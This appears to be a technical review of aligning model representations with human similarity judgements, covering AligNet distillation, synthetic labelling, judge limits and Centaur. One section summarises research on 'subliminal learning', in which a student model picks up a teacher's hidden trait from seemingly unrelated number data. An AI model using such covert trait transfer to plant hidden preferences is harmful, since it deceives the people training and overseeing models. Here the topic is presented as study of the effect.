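| THINGS | 61.70 | 59.44 to 62.54 | 3 of 7 | 44.24 | 46.44 to 49.97 | 7 of 7 |
| Levels, coarse | 68.03 | 65.70 to 68.60 | 3 of 7 | 50.24 | 49.37 to 58.82 | 6 of 7 |
| Levels, fine | 58.86 | 58.93 to 62.92 | 7 of 7 | 57.27 | 55.31 to 59.76 | 4 of 7 |
| Levels, class-boundary | 93.11 | 93.09 to 94.24 | 6 of 7 | 90.42 | 88.46 to 93.18 | 6 of 7 |
| Arranged photographs, 118 images | 0.723 | 0.739 to 0.751 | 7 of 7 | 0.226 | 0.366 to 0.540 | 7 of 7 |
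| Arranged photographs, second set | 0.638 | 0.656 to 0.665 | 7 of 7 | 0.267 | 0.360 to 0.486 | 7 of 7 |

On coarse-grained triplets, ViT-L, DINOv2 and SigLIP ViT-B beat the adapted teacher by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Judging by the number of participants and trials, Levels has nearly 30,000 triplets. If a third of them are coarse-grained, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the three students are best described as matching the teacher.

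The fine-grained results are stronger, because all seven students beat the teacher, though ViT-S did so by only 0.07 points. DINOv1 had the largest lead, but it doesn't show that a student can correct the teacher's errors, because its accuracy was already 62.92% before AligNet training and didn't change. ViT-L is a better example, since it rose from 40.75% to 59.51% and passed a teacher that had started 18 points ahead. It may have combined the teacher's similarities with distinctions it had learned in pretraining, or averaged out some of the teacher's errors in placing photographs.

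Students of the unadapted teacher improved on it by much more. ViT-S's score on coarse-grained triplets rose from 40.08% to 58.82%, over eight points above SigLIP, which labelled its data. So the students did not copy all of SigLIP's errors in ordering broad categories. The choice of triplets may have helped, because the student learns mostly from comparisons between similar and dissimilar things and has to infer the relations among three unrelated objects with little guidance.

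DINOv2 did worse on coarse-grained triplets after UnAligNet training. This is a clear case of inheritance, because DINOv2 had originally done better on them than its teacher.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP So400m on labels produced by its own adapted version. The model improved on all four BREEDS tests, but the adapter had already added human information to the labels, so this isn't a clear case of a model correcting itself. On one of the tests, some smaller students outperformed the teacher, which Muttenthaler and colleagues regard as suggestive evidence that the human data matter more than SigLIP's knowledge for this kind of task.

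Accuracy alone can't show which mistakes a student has inherited, because two models that each miss 40% of triplets may miss the same ones or largely different ones. The 2023 language experiments measured how often students agreed with their teachers on examples the teachers got wrong. The AligNet results don't include this measurement for Levels, though it would be simple to make because the students and the human answers are public.

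### Losses and shared blind spots

Some students got worse at tasks far from AligNet's purpose, as the SigLIP students did on corrupted images and artistic renditions. For SigLIP 2, a newer version that started out stronger, AligNet training had a negligible or harmful effect on such tests.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested five models on human judgements of small image patches with blur, noise and similar alterations. DINOv1 got worse on the distortion part of the test, by 0.4 points on one kind of distortion and 0.9 on the other. DINOv2 didn't change significantly, and the other three improved slightly. The test used only the first five layers of each network, and AligNet training affects these less than the last layers.

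These losses look more like forgetting than inheritance. All the students had the same teacher, so an inherited fault would probably appear in most of them, but only some got worse. Settling the question would require comparing the images that the student newly gets wrong with those that the teacher gets wrong.

Students are more likely to inherit errors in how the teacher organizes broad categories. The ViT-B that started from random weights learned about images only from AligNet's triplets, yet it did almost as well on THINGS as the pretrained students and matched them on two BREEDS tests. But its one-shot ImageNet accuracy was about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B. The triplet labels alone are evidently enough to determine most of the broad organization, so every student would probably inherit an error in it.

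Inherited errors matter to anyone who uses several aligned models to check one another. Three models that each make errors independently on 10% of images are all wrong on only 0.1%, but if they inherited the same errors from one teacher, they are all wrong on 10%, and comparing their answers won't reveal those errors. AligNet made its students' representations much more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models with different teachers.

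People also rated the pairs on which an AligNet and an UnAligNet student disagreed most, and every participant sided more often with the AligNet student. These ratings can't reveal errors inherited from the teacher either, because both students learned from SigLIP. If SigLIP misplaces an object and the adapter fails to fix it, the two students will tend to make the same mistake, and the pair won't be among those people rated.

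### Can a teacher pass on traits through unrelated data?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that have no visible connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal.

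The effect is real, but it depends on the model and how it is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves. With LoRA at rank 32, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512, and across their experiments the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also largely depended on using the same standing instructions in training and testing. When the researchers removed those instructions for the test, the share at rank 32 fell to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

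Calling this transfer a LoRA artefact may be an overstatement, because Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why teacher and student must start from the same weights. The trait slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces, and this shift depends on arbitrary details of the teacher's internal structure. Only a student with nearly the same structure will link the shift to the same trait. This would also explain why earlier experiments found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removes the effect.

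Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely for most AligNet students. They started from different weights than the teacher, and training could change all their parameters. The exception is SigLIP So400m when it learns from its own adapted labels, because teacher and student then start from the same weights. For the other students, errors in the labels themselves matter much more. The labels contain the teacher's similarities, so a student can learn a mistake about lizards directly from them, without any hidden signal.

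### What happens over repeated rounds?

A student can label data for the next student, and under the self-training theorem, repeating this can reduce the error further. With $c = 6$ and $\mu = 0.5\%$, an initial error of 15% falls to at most 7.2% after one round, 4.1% after two and 2.8% after three, and the bound approaches 2% with more rounds. This holds only if every new teacher meets the theorem's conditions, including the limit of one third on its error in each class.

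Consistent errors accumulate over successive rounds. If every round adds systematic errors on another 2% of triplets and corrects none of the old ones, the total reaches 10% after five rounds. Each new student could still agree closely with its teacher, so measuring only that agreement would not reveal the problem.

Experiments provide limited support for repeated rounds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used two models of intermediate size between a weak teacher and a strong student. On chess puzzles, several small steps worked better than one large one. In preliminary tests, the gain was small on language tasks, and there was none in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

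AligNet used a single round of teacher-to-student training. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP 2 model as a stronger teacher in future. In any further rounds, fitting a new adapter to the human answers would be safer than using students as teachers, because errors about the objects in THINGS would be checked against those answers each time, although errors about other objects would not.

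### Mistakes that the judges share

The people who judged the Levels triplets were a fairly narrow group. They joined through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and had to be 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and not colour-blind. Their average age was 32. The THINGS answers also came from online crowdsourcing. If people recruited this way tend to group certain foods, tools or animals differently from people elsewhere, the adapter learns their grouping from THINGS, and that grouping counts as correct in Levels because similar people judged the triplets.

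The checks on participants may have narrowed the group slightly further. Muttenthaler and colleagues excluded 19 out of 508 people for failing more than 10% of the control triplets. They had chosen these triplets because models were confident about them and everyone in a pilot study had agreed. This is a sensible way to find inattentive participants, but it could also exclude someone who consistently groups things in an unusual way. Excluding so few people can't have changed the scores much.

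Scoring against the majority answer removes minority views more thoroughly than VICE's probabilities do. If one person in five consistently sorts objects by use and the rest sort by appearance, the majority answer doesn't reflect the difference at all. VICE's probabilities reflect it, but only as uncertainty, even though each person's preference is stable.

Some human judgements are also wrong for a given purpose. Asked to pick the odd one out of a dolphin, a shark and a cow, many people would probably choose the cow, because the other two live in the sea and have similar shapes. A biologist searching for mammals would need the shark to be the odd one out, so a model that matched the majority perfectly would make that search worse.

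Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and more complex relations between objects, and that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable. They leave open how a model could learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections.

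Classification tests provide a partial check because they don't use similarity judgements. A student that grouped dolphins with sharks could become less accurate at recognising mammals. But people also chose ImageNet's categories and labels, and BREEDS builds its broad groups from ImageNet classes. Mahner and colleagues' test on macaque neurons depends less on human judgement, but predicting the neurons' responses better doesn't show that a particular grouping is correct.

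A more direct test would give the same triplets to groups that are likely to differ, such as people from several cultures, or biologists and non-biologists. Where the groups disagree, comparing their answers with the students' would show whose judgements the students had learned. If the students' answers matched those of people like the THINGS participants even where experts had good reason to answer differently, the error would probably come from the human data and not SigLIP, and training on more labels from the same teacher would not fix it.

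## Can synthetic judgements replace further human ones?

More labels from AligNet's teacher would repeat its errors, but labels from a different kind of model might not. General-purpose chat models are the obvious candidates, because they learned from a vast amount of human writing and anyone can ask them to pick the odd one out. The two Gemini models tested on Levels agree with people less than the teacher does on broad categories, although one of them agrees more on fine distinctions. Synthetic judgements can rarely replace more than half of the human ones needed to measure how well a model agrees with people. They can be much more useful in training, because they also carry knowledge about images.

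### How well do general models judge similarity?

Muttenthaler and colleagues gave two Gemini models the Levels triplets with nearly the same instructions that people received. The models saw the three images in sequence, named the odd one out and then explained their choice. The table compares the Gemini models' accuracy, in percent, with that of AligNet's teacher and seven students.

| Triplets | AligNet's teacher | AligNet's students | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
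|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 68.0 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.3 | 55.0 |
| Fine | 58.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Class-boundary | 93.1 | 93.1 to 94.2 | 89.9 | 89.2 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues' conclusion that neither Gemini model reaches AligNet's performance holds for coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets, but on fine-grained triplets Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the teacher by 2.4 points and also beats five of the seven students. Combining the teacher's labels for broad categories with Gemini's labels for comparisons within a category might be better than using either alone, but Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test this.

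Newer models may be better judges. In the visual grouping tests of *More Accurate, Less Human*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate (0.821) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.838), and both were more accurate than people (0.719). But on a second score, with a human ceiling of 0.489, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.478 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.372. Grouping is a different task from judging similarity, so this is indirect evidence at best.

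Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected the largest set of model judgements in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They tested two models on the 4.7 million THINGS triplets, giving Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs and ChatGPT-3.5 the objects' names and dictionary-style definitions. They then fitted SPoSE to each model's answers, as Hebart and colleagues had done with the human answers.

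SPoSE predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's held-out answers and 63.4% of Gemini's. These figures measure how regular each model's own answers were, not how often the model agreed with people. Comparing each model's 66 dimensions with the 66 from people is a better guide to agreement. In that comparison, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension.

People's answers produced dimensions for white, red, black, and tubular or rounded shapes. ChatGPT's answers produced nothing similar, which is unsurprising because it was given only definitions. Gemini was given the photographs, but its answers still produced no dimension for red or black. Both models split food and animals into finer categories than people did, such as vegetables and frozen treats. The models' answers also depended on fewer properties. For Gemini, 2 to 10 dimensions per object were enough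 to reproduce nearly all of SPoSE's accuracy, compared with 7 to 13 for people. A student model trained on such labels would probably learn to neglect colour and shape.

A single answer from these models was also about as noisy as a single person's. Du and colleagues set the randomness of the answers close to zero and repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each. The noise ceilings estimated from these repeats were 65.1% for ChatGPT and 73.8% for Gemini, compared with 67.2% for people.

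The model answers were also not always cheaper than human ones. THINGS participants earned ten cents for 20 triplets, or half a cent per answer. The researchers wanted to include GPT-4 too, but stopped at 2,171 triplets because of the cost.

### The way of asking matters

A model's similarity judgements can vary considerably with how the question is asked. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a language model's triplet answers explained 80% of the variance in distances estimated from human triplet answers. When the same model rated pairs of objects instead, its ratings explained only 14%.

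Du and colleagues found that a chat model's answers can be much more human-like than its internal vectors. For 48 objects, they compared human similarities with the triplet choices of Qwen2-VL, a small open model that processes images and text, and with the cosine similarities of its vectors. The choices correlated with the human data at 0.70 and the vectors at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. A student trained on a judge's answers might therefore learn structure that the judge's own vectors don't show.

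Training a model to follow instructions seems to matter more than its size for matching human representations. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 open models on 128 THINGS objects, presented as words. Models with instruction training matched human representations significantly better than those without it. Parameter count, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion, had little influence, and neither did pretraining on images.

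Pairwise ratings can work well with more careful prompts. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT models example ratings in the prompt and averaged ten answers for each pair. The sounds, tastes and colours appeared only as text, such as a frequency or a colour code. The best GPT model in each case correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The figure for consonants is close to the correlation between two halves of the human participants, which was only 0.63.

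GPT-4's ratings matched people's no better when it saw images of the colours (a correlation of 0.77) than when it read their names (0.79). *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* also found that representations from language models explained human similarity judgements best, for both pictures and text. This may be why text-only judges do reasonably well on objects, even though they cannot see the colours in a particular photograph.

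Marjieh and colleagues also asked people and models to name 330 colours from a fixed list. GPT-4 most often answered turquoise for 46 of the colours, while people did so for only 15. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues into the light and dark categories that Russian speakers use. The language of the prompt affects whose judgements the model imitates, so using English prompts to label millions of triplets also affects whose judgements every student model trained on them learns.

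Two results suggest caution about high scores on single items. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the representations of Llama 3 70B predict THINGS answers, but not up to the noise ceiling. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models matched human ratings of individual sentences fairly well. But they matched the relations between sentences much less well than people matched one another, and a similarity judge has to get relations between items right.

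### Correcting a synthetic average with a few human labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a vision model picks the same odd one out as people on new photographs. A judge model can label 100,000 triplets, but its errors will distort the result. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the distortion and subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

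$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

The score $s_j$ is 1 if the vision model agrees with people on triplet $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tilde s_j$ is the same score for agreement with the judge. The first sum covers $N$ triplets that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers $n$ triplets that both people and the judge have labelled.

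If the vision model agrees with the judge on 70% of the 100,000 triplets, the first term is 0.70. On another 1,000 triplets, it agrees with the judge 69% of the time and with people 62% of the time. The judge's answers therefore overstate the model's agreement with people by seven points, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 63%. The estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is, provided that both sets of triplets are random draws from the same source.

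The corrected estimate can still be imprecise, because the correction comes from only 1,000 triplets. If the judge's scores have little to do with people's, the correction adds more noise than the synthetic labels remove. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. With the best weight, and unlimited synthetic labels, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(s)}{n}$$

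where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. The factor $1-\rho^2$ is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores cannot predict. Without the judge, the variance would be $\text{Var}(s)/n$, so the judge makes the human sample worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times its size. The table shows this for 1,000 human-labelled triplets.

| Correlation ρ | Worth with 10,000 synthetic labels | Worth with unlimited synthetic labels |
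|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,089 | 1,099 |
| 0.5 | 1,294 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,803 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 3,793 | 5,263 |

A correlation of 0.7 between synthetic and human judgements roughly doubles the effective size of the human sample. Having unlimited synthetic labels rather than ten per human label adds very little unless the correlation is high. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of right-or-wrong scores.

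### A judge no better than the model it judges

High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's verdicts on a model are right less often than the model is, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The human sample is then worth at most twice its size, so the judge saves at most half the human labels. The theorem assumes only that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time.

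A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 triplets, and the judge is also wrong about the model's answers on 10. In the best case, the judge flags all ten real errors and ten correct answers, so half of the errors it reports are false. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the human sample is worth 1.8 times its size. If some of the judge's ten mistakes are missed errors instead, the correlation is lower.

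The limit can be higher when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when checking a solution to a puzzle. Odd-one-out judgements don't have this advantage, because the judge has to do the same task as the model.

Figures from Levels suggest that synthetic judgements would replace even fewer human ones. If a student matches people on 68% of coarse-grained triplets and a judge matches them on 61.3%, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, the correlation would be about 0.39, assuming their errors are independent and spread evenly over the two wrong answers. Adding the judge's labels to 1,000 human-labelled triplets would then be about as informative as having 1,180 human-labelled triplets. Real errors are not independent, since some triplets are hard for everyone, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

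Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the gain sometimes came close to a factor of two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of single answers helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

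Leaving out the correction is risky even with an accurate judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. Each extra correct answer is a disagreement with the judge, so A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on only 90, and the judge ranks the worse model first. Dorner and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, put the ten best models badly out of order.

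AligNet's teacher would be an especially poor judge of its own students, which may agree with it because they have learned its mistakes. The correction would remove this bias from the average, but a different student would need a new correction.

Judges can also be much better on some kinds of triplet than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro is right on 90% of class-boundary triplets but only 61% of coarse-grained ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven quality can bias an evaluation, and proposes estimating a judge's error rates separately for different parts of the data. Each kind of triplet therefore needs its own human sample. The same paper lists sensitivity to the order of the options among the common faults of model judges. Showing each triplet in all six orders and averaging the answers would cancel this sensitivity, but would take six times as many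 model calls.

### Do the same limits apply to training?

These results concern estimating a single number, a model's average score, and the factor of two does not apply to training. Synthetic labels can help a student model even when they contain nothing new about people, because they also pass on the teacher's knowledge of images, as SigLIP's labels did in AligNet.

This benefit also has a limit, since using more than ten million triplets did not further improve AligNet's students on other tasks. Once a student has learned all it can from one teacher, further gains have to come from a different source.

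In principle, the same correction could be part of the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ell_j(\theta) - \tilde\ell_j(\theta)\right)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the human answer to triplet $j$ and $\tilde\ell_j$ is the loss on the synthetic one. For any model fixed in advance, this expression equals, on average, the loss on human answers, even if the synthetic labels are biased. But training uses the same $n$ triplets to choose the parameters $\theta$. A large network could lower the second sum by memorising the human-labelled photographs, and the correction would then not generalise to other images. This risk is smaller for a linear adapter, which is another reason to use scarce human data on the teacher and not directly on the student.

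Nobody appears to have published a version of AligNet with a chat model as the labeller. It would need far fewer than ten million answers, since about 100,000 triplets preserved most of the gain in one-shot classification. Showing each triplet in all six orders would take 600,000 queries and give a rough soft label. Du and colleagues suggest first improving the chat models' judgements by fine-tuning them on triplets that include both the human choice and the property behind it. The quality of the labels would then depend on human data again.

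### Which human judgements are worth buying?

More answers about the 1,854 THINGS photographs are probably the worst training data to buy. Tripling the number of answers added detail to the SPoSE map but hardly changed its accuracy. New photographs are more promising, and the THINGS database already has more than 24,000 that the published judgements don't cover. If 4.7 million answers were spread over all 26,000 photographs, each photograph would appear in about 540 triplets, compared with 7,600 now. That may be too few to position each photograph independently on a detailed map, but an adapter only has to learn one rule that applies to all of them. The extra photographs would also allow comparisons between two pictures of the same kind of object.

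Human judgements about new kinds of object should help where THINGS covers objects poorly. AligNet brought no clear improvement on fruits, furniture and vegetables, so collecting judgements about these would directly test whether gaps in THINGS are the reason.

ImageNet-HSJ (Roads and Love, 2021) is the largest existing set of human judgements on other photographs. It covers 50,000 ImageNet images, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* took its trials from this set. On each screen, people picked the two of eight images most similar to a query. There are 28 possible pairs, so one screen can yield up to 4.8 bits, three times as much as a triplet. Each screen also gives 12 comparisons, because both chosen images are judged more similar to the query than each of the six others.

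Even with efficient screens, 50,000 images allow far too many combinations to try. Roads and Love therefore used active selection, choosing screens about the parts of their map that were most uncertain. This method has to distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. Another answer is valuable when the model can't yet predict what people would say, but it adds little information when people disagree about a triplet, as they may with knife, table and candelabra.

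A group of models fitted separately to the same data can tell the two apart. If $p_m$ is the set of probabilities that model $m$ gives the three answers, the expected information from asking a person is

$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose three models all give each answer a probability of one third. Their average is as uncertain as each model, so $I$ is zero and the question isn't worth asking. Now suppose each model gives 90% to a different answer and 5% to each of the others. The average is again one third for every answer, but $I$ is about 1.02 bits, because a single human answer would show which model is most likely right. AligNet's soft labels come from one teacher and look the same in both cases.

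More judgements of the same kind may add little. An ordinary adapter barely improved the AligNet models, even with about a million trials derived from ImageNet-HSJ. Information about context, which THINGS triplets don't record, helped most.

Testing needs randomly chosen triplets, because actively chosen ones overrepresent cases where the current model's predictions are uncertain. Prediction-powered inference also needs a random human-labelled sample. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* examines how many human labels are needed to check a model judge, and derives a bound for one common measure of agreement. If a model's odd-one-out accuracy is about 62%, testing it on about 2,400 random triplets gives a standard error of one percentage point.

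A test set of this size, with five answers to each of 2,400 triplets, would cost about £280 in basic pay at the rate Levels participants received. A synthetic judge that halved the number of human answers needed would save about £140, so there is little reason to collect fewer human answers here. With a fixed budget, single answers to more triplets would measure average agreement with individual people more precisely than repeated answers to fewer triplets. Repeated answers are worth paying for when the test needs a majority answer or an estimate of how much people disagree.

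The test should use photographs whose human judgements were not used to train the teacher or the judge. AligNet's teacher was trained on human judgements from THINGS but not from Levels, so it should be tested on Levels. Chat models are harder to test fairly, because their training data may include published judgements. Marjieh and colleagues therefore collected new human ratings for pitch and consonants, which the GPT models could not have been trained on.

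## Does the same trade-off appear in language models?

Language models show a milder version of the trade-off. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about ten million human choices, predicts new people's choices well in familiar experiments, and in unfamiliar ones it usually predicts better than the model it was fine-tuned from. However, longer training made it overfit. Reward models, which learn which answers people prefer, have a more serious problem, because training a language model on their scores teaches it to produce answers that they wrongly score highly.

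### Do language models lack coarse structure?

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that language models may share the weakness they found in vision models. A model trained to predict the next word mostly learns to choose between likely words. After "the vet examined the", it must choose between words like "dog" and "cat", but the training does little to shape how it represents "trombone" relative to "ladder". The researchers expect that alignment could help here too, but they tested only vision models.

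The evidence since then is indirect, and the conjecture is still largely untested. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models, for instance, but didn't separate coarse judgements from fine ones, as Levels does for images.

Psych-101, the dataset behind Centaur, includes the THINGS odd-one-out task in text form. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports how well several models predict people's answers before and after fine-tuning on all of Psych-101. The scores are the average negative log probability of the human choice, so lower is better. Guessing scores 1.10, and a specialised cognitive model scores 0.83.

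| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Centaur) | 1.14 | 0.81 |

Every untuned model does worse than guessing. They may still have the relevant structure, because a model can also score badly by being overconfident or by assigning probability to other kinds of reply. After tuning, the smallest model nearly matches the largest. But the test holds out participants, not objects, so it resembles testing a vision model on new triplets of photographs it has already seen.

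### How Centaur was trained

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything one participant saw, and that participant's responses. The transcripts include 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as gambling, memory tests and category learning.

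The researchers froze Llama 3.1 70B and trained rank-8 LoRA adapters, equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters, in all its linear layers. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so the model didn't use capacity to learn to write instructions.

Although their share is only 0.15%, the adapters have about 105 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, the estimate used earlier for LoRA, they can store about 210 million bits. If each choice carries one or two bits, all the choices together carry 11 to 21 million bits. The adapters could therefore have memorised every choice, and Binz and colleagues did find overfitting when they trained for longer. They stopped after a single pass through the data, which probably did more to prevent overfitting than the low rank did.

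### New people, altered tasks and new domains

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table again gives average negative log probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
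| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options in place of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

The other rows are stronger tests because the experiment changes as well as the person. In the second row, a task about spaceships became one about magic carpets. In the third, people chose among three slot-machine-like options, while the closest task in the training data had two. The specialised model had learned its settings from that two-option task, so part of Centaur's large lead in this row reflects that model's inflexibility. Tuning also helped with logical reasoning, although Psych-101 contained no studies of it.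 Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur for forgetting on standard machine-learning benchmarks. Its performance remained stable overall and improved on some of them. But Oh and Gobet trained smaller models in much the same way and found a measurable decline in abilities far from the training data.

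### Did the internal representations become more human?

Binz and colleagues tested this with brain scans. In one dataset, 94 people each made 300 choices in a scanner, in a task with cover stories that were not in Centaur's training data. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted brain activity from the model's internal vectors, then tested it on a separate part of the scan. Centaur's vectors predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer tested.

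The second dataset came from five people who read 1,000 short sentences. Pooled across layers, the advantage was only 0.007 in correlation (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant difference.

The first result is good evidence that tuning on choices usefully changed the information inside the network. It is weaker evidence that the representation is human-aligned in the sense used for images, where distances between vectors should match human similarity judgements. A regression, like a linear adapter, can give large weights to features that barely affect distances, so Centaur's vectors could predict brain activity better without their distances matching human similarity any better.

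### The critics' tests

Several groups have asked whether Centaur predicts people's choices for the wrong reasons. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when it received no task description, but on other tasks it did worse than them when it received no record of earlier choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their responses, so a model can predict the next one fairly well from this habit alone.

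Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A third contained only the sequence of key presses. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four in the third.

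Liu and Ding interpret this as overfitting to superficial patterns. Their best evidence is the version with only key presses, because it contains nothing about the task. The result with the false instruction is harder to interpret. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript shows one who doesn't always press J, so a sensible observer would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts than with any altered version, so it was using some of the deleted information.

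In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play through whole experiments, feeding back its own choices instead of a person's. In a task where the better of two options changes halfway through, Centaur never switched in some runs. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, using different measures.

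A model that relies on repetition would behave this way. It predicts a real person well because the person's own history shows when they switch, but without that history, nothing prompts the model to switch. Namazova and colleagues also tested a card-sorting task absent from Centaur's training, and a specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them.

Other objections concern what Centaur explains. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that it lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that it can recall far more digits than a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour and not of cognition. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a model that fails as a theory can still generalise well.

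### How strong is the case for shortcuts?

Oh and Gobet ran the broadest test, on eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They removed parts of the prompt and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. A score of 1 means the model kept all of it, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| What the prompt contained | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
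| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague placeholders for what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of possible responses | −0.26 |

The models' predictions depended little on the instructions but heavily on the content of each trial, so on average earlier choices alone were not enough to predict later ones. The scores below zero probably understate how much earlier choices can predict, because a prompt full of phrases like "some points" is unlike anything in training, and an unfamiliar prompt can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. Retraining a model on choices alone would be a fairer test. The results also come from models of up to 14 billion parameters, not from Centaur itself.

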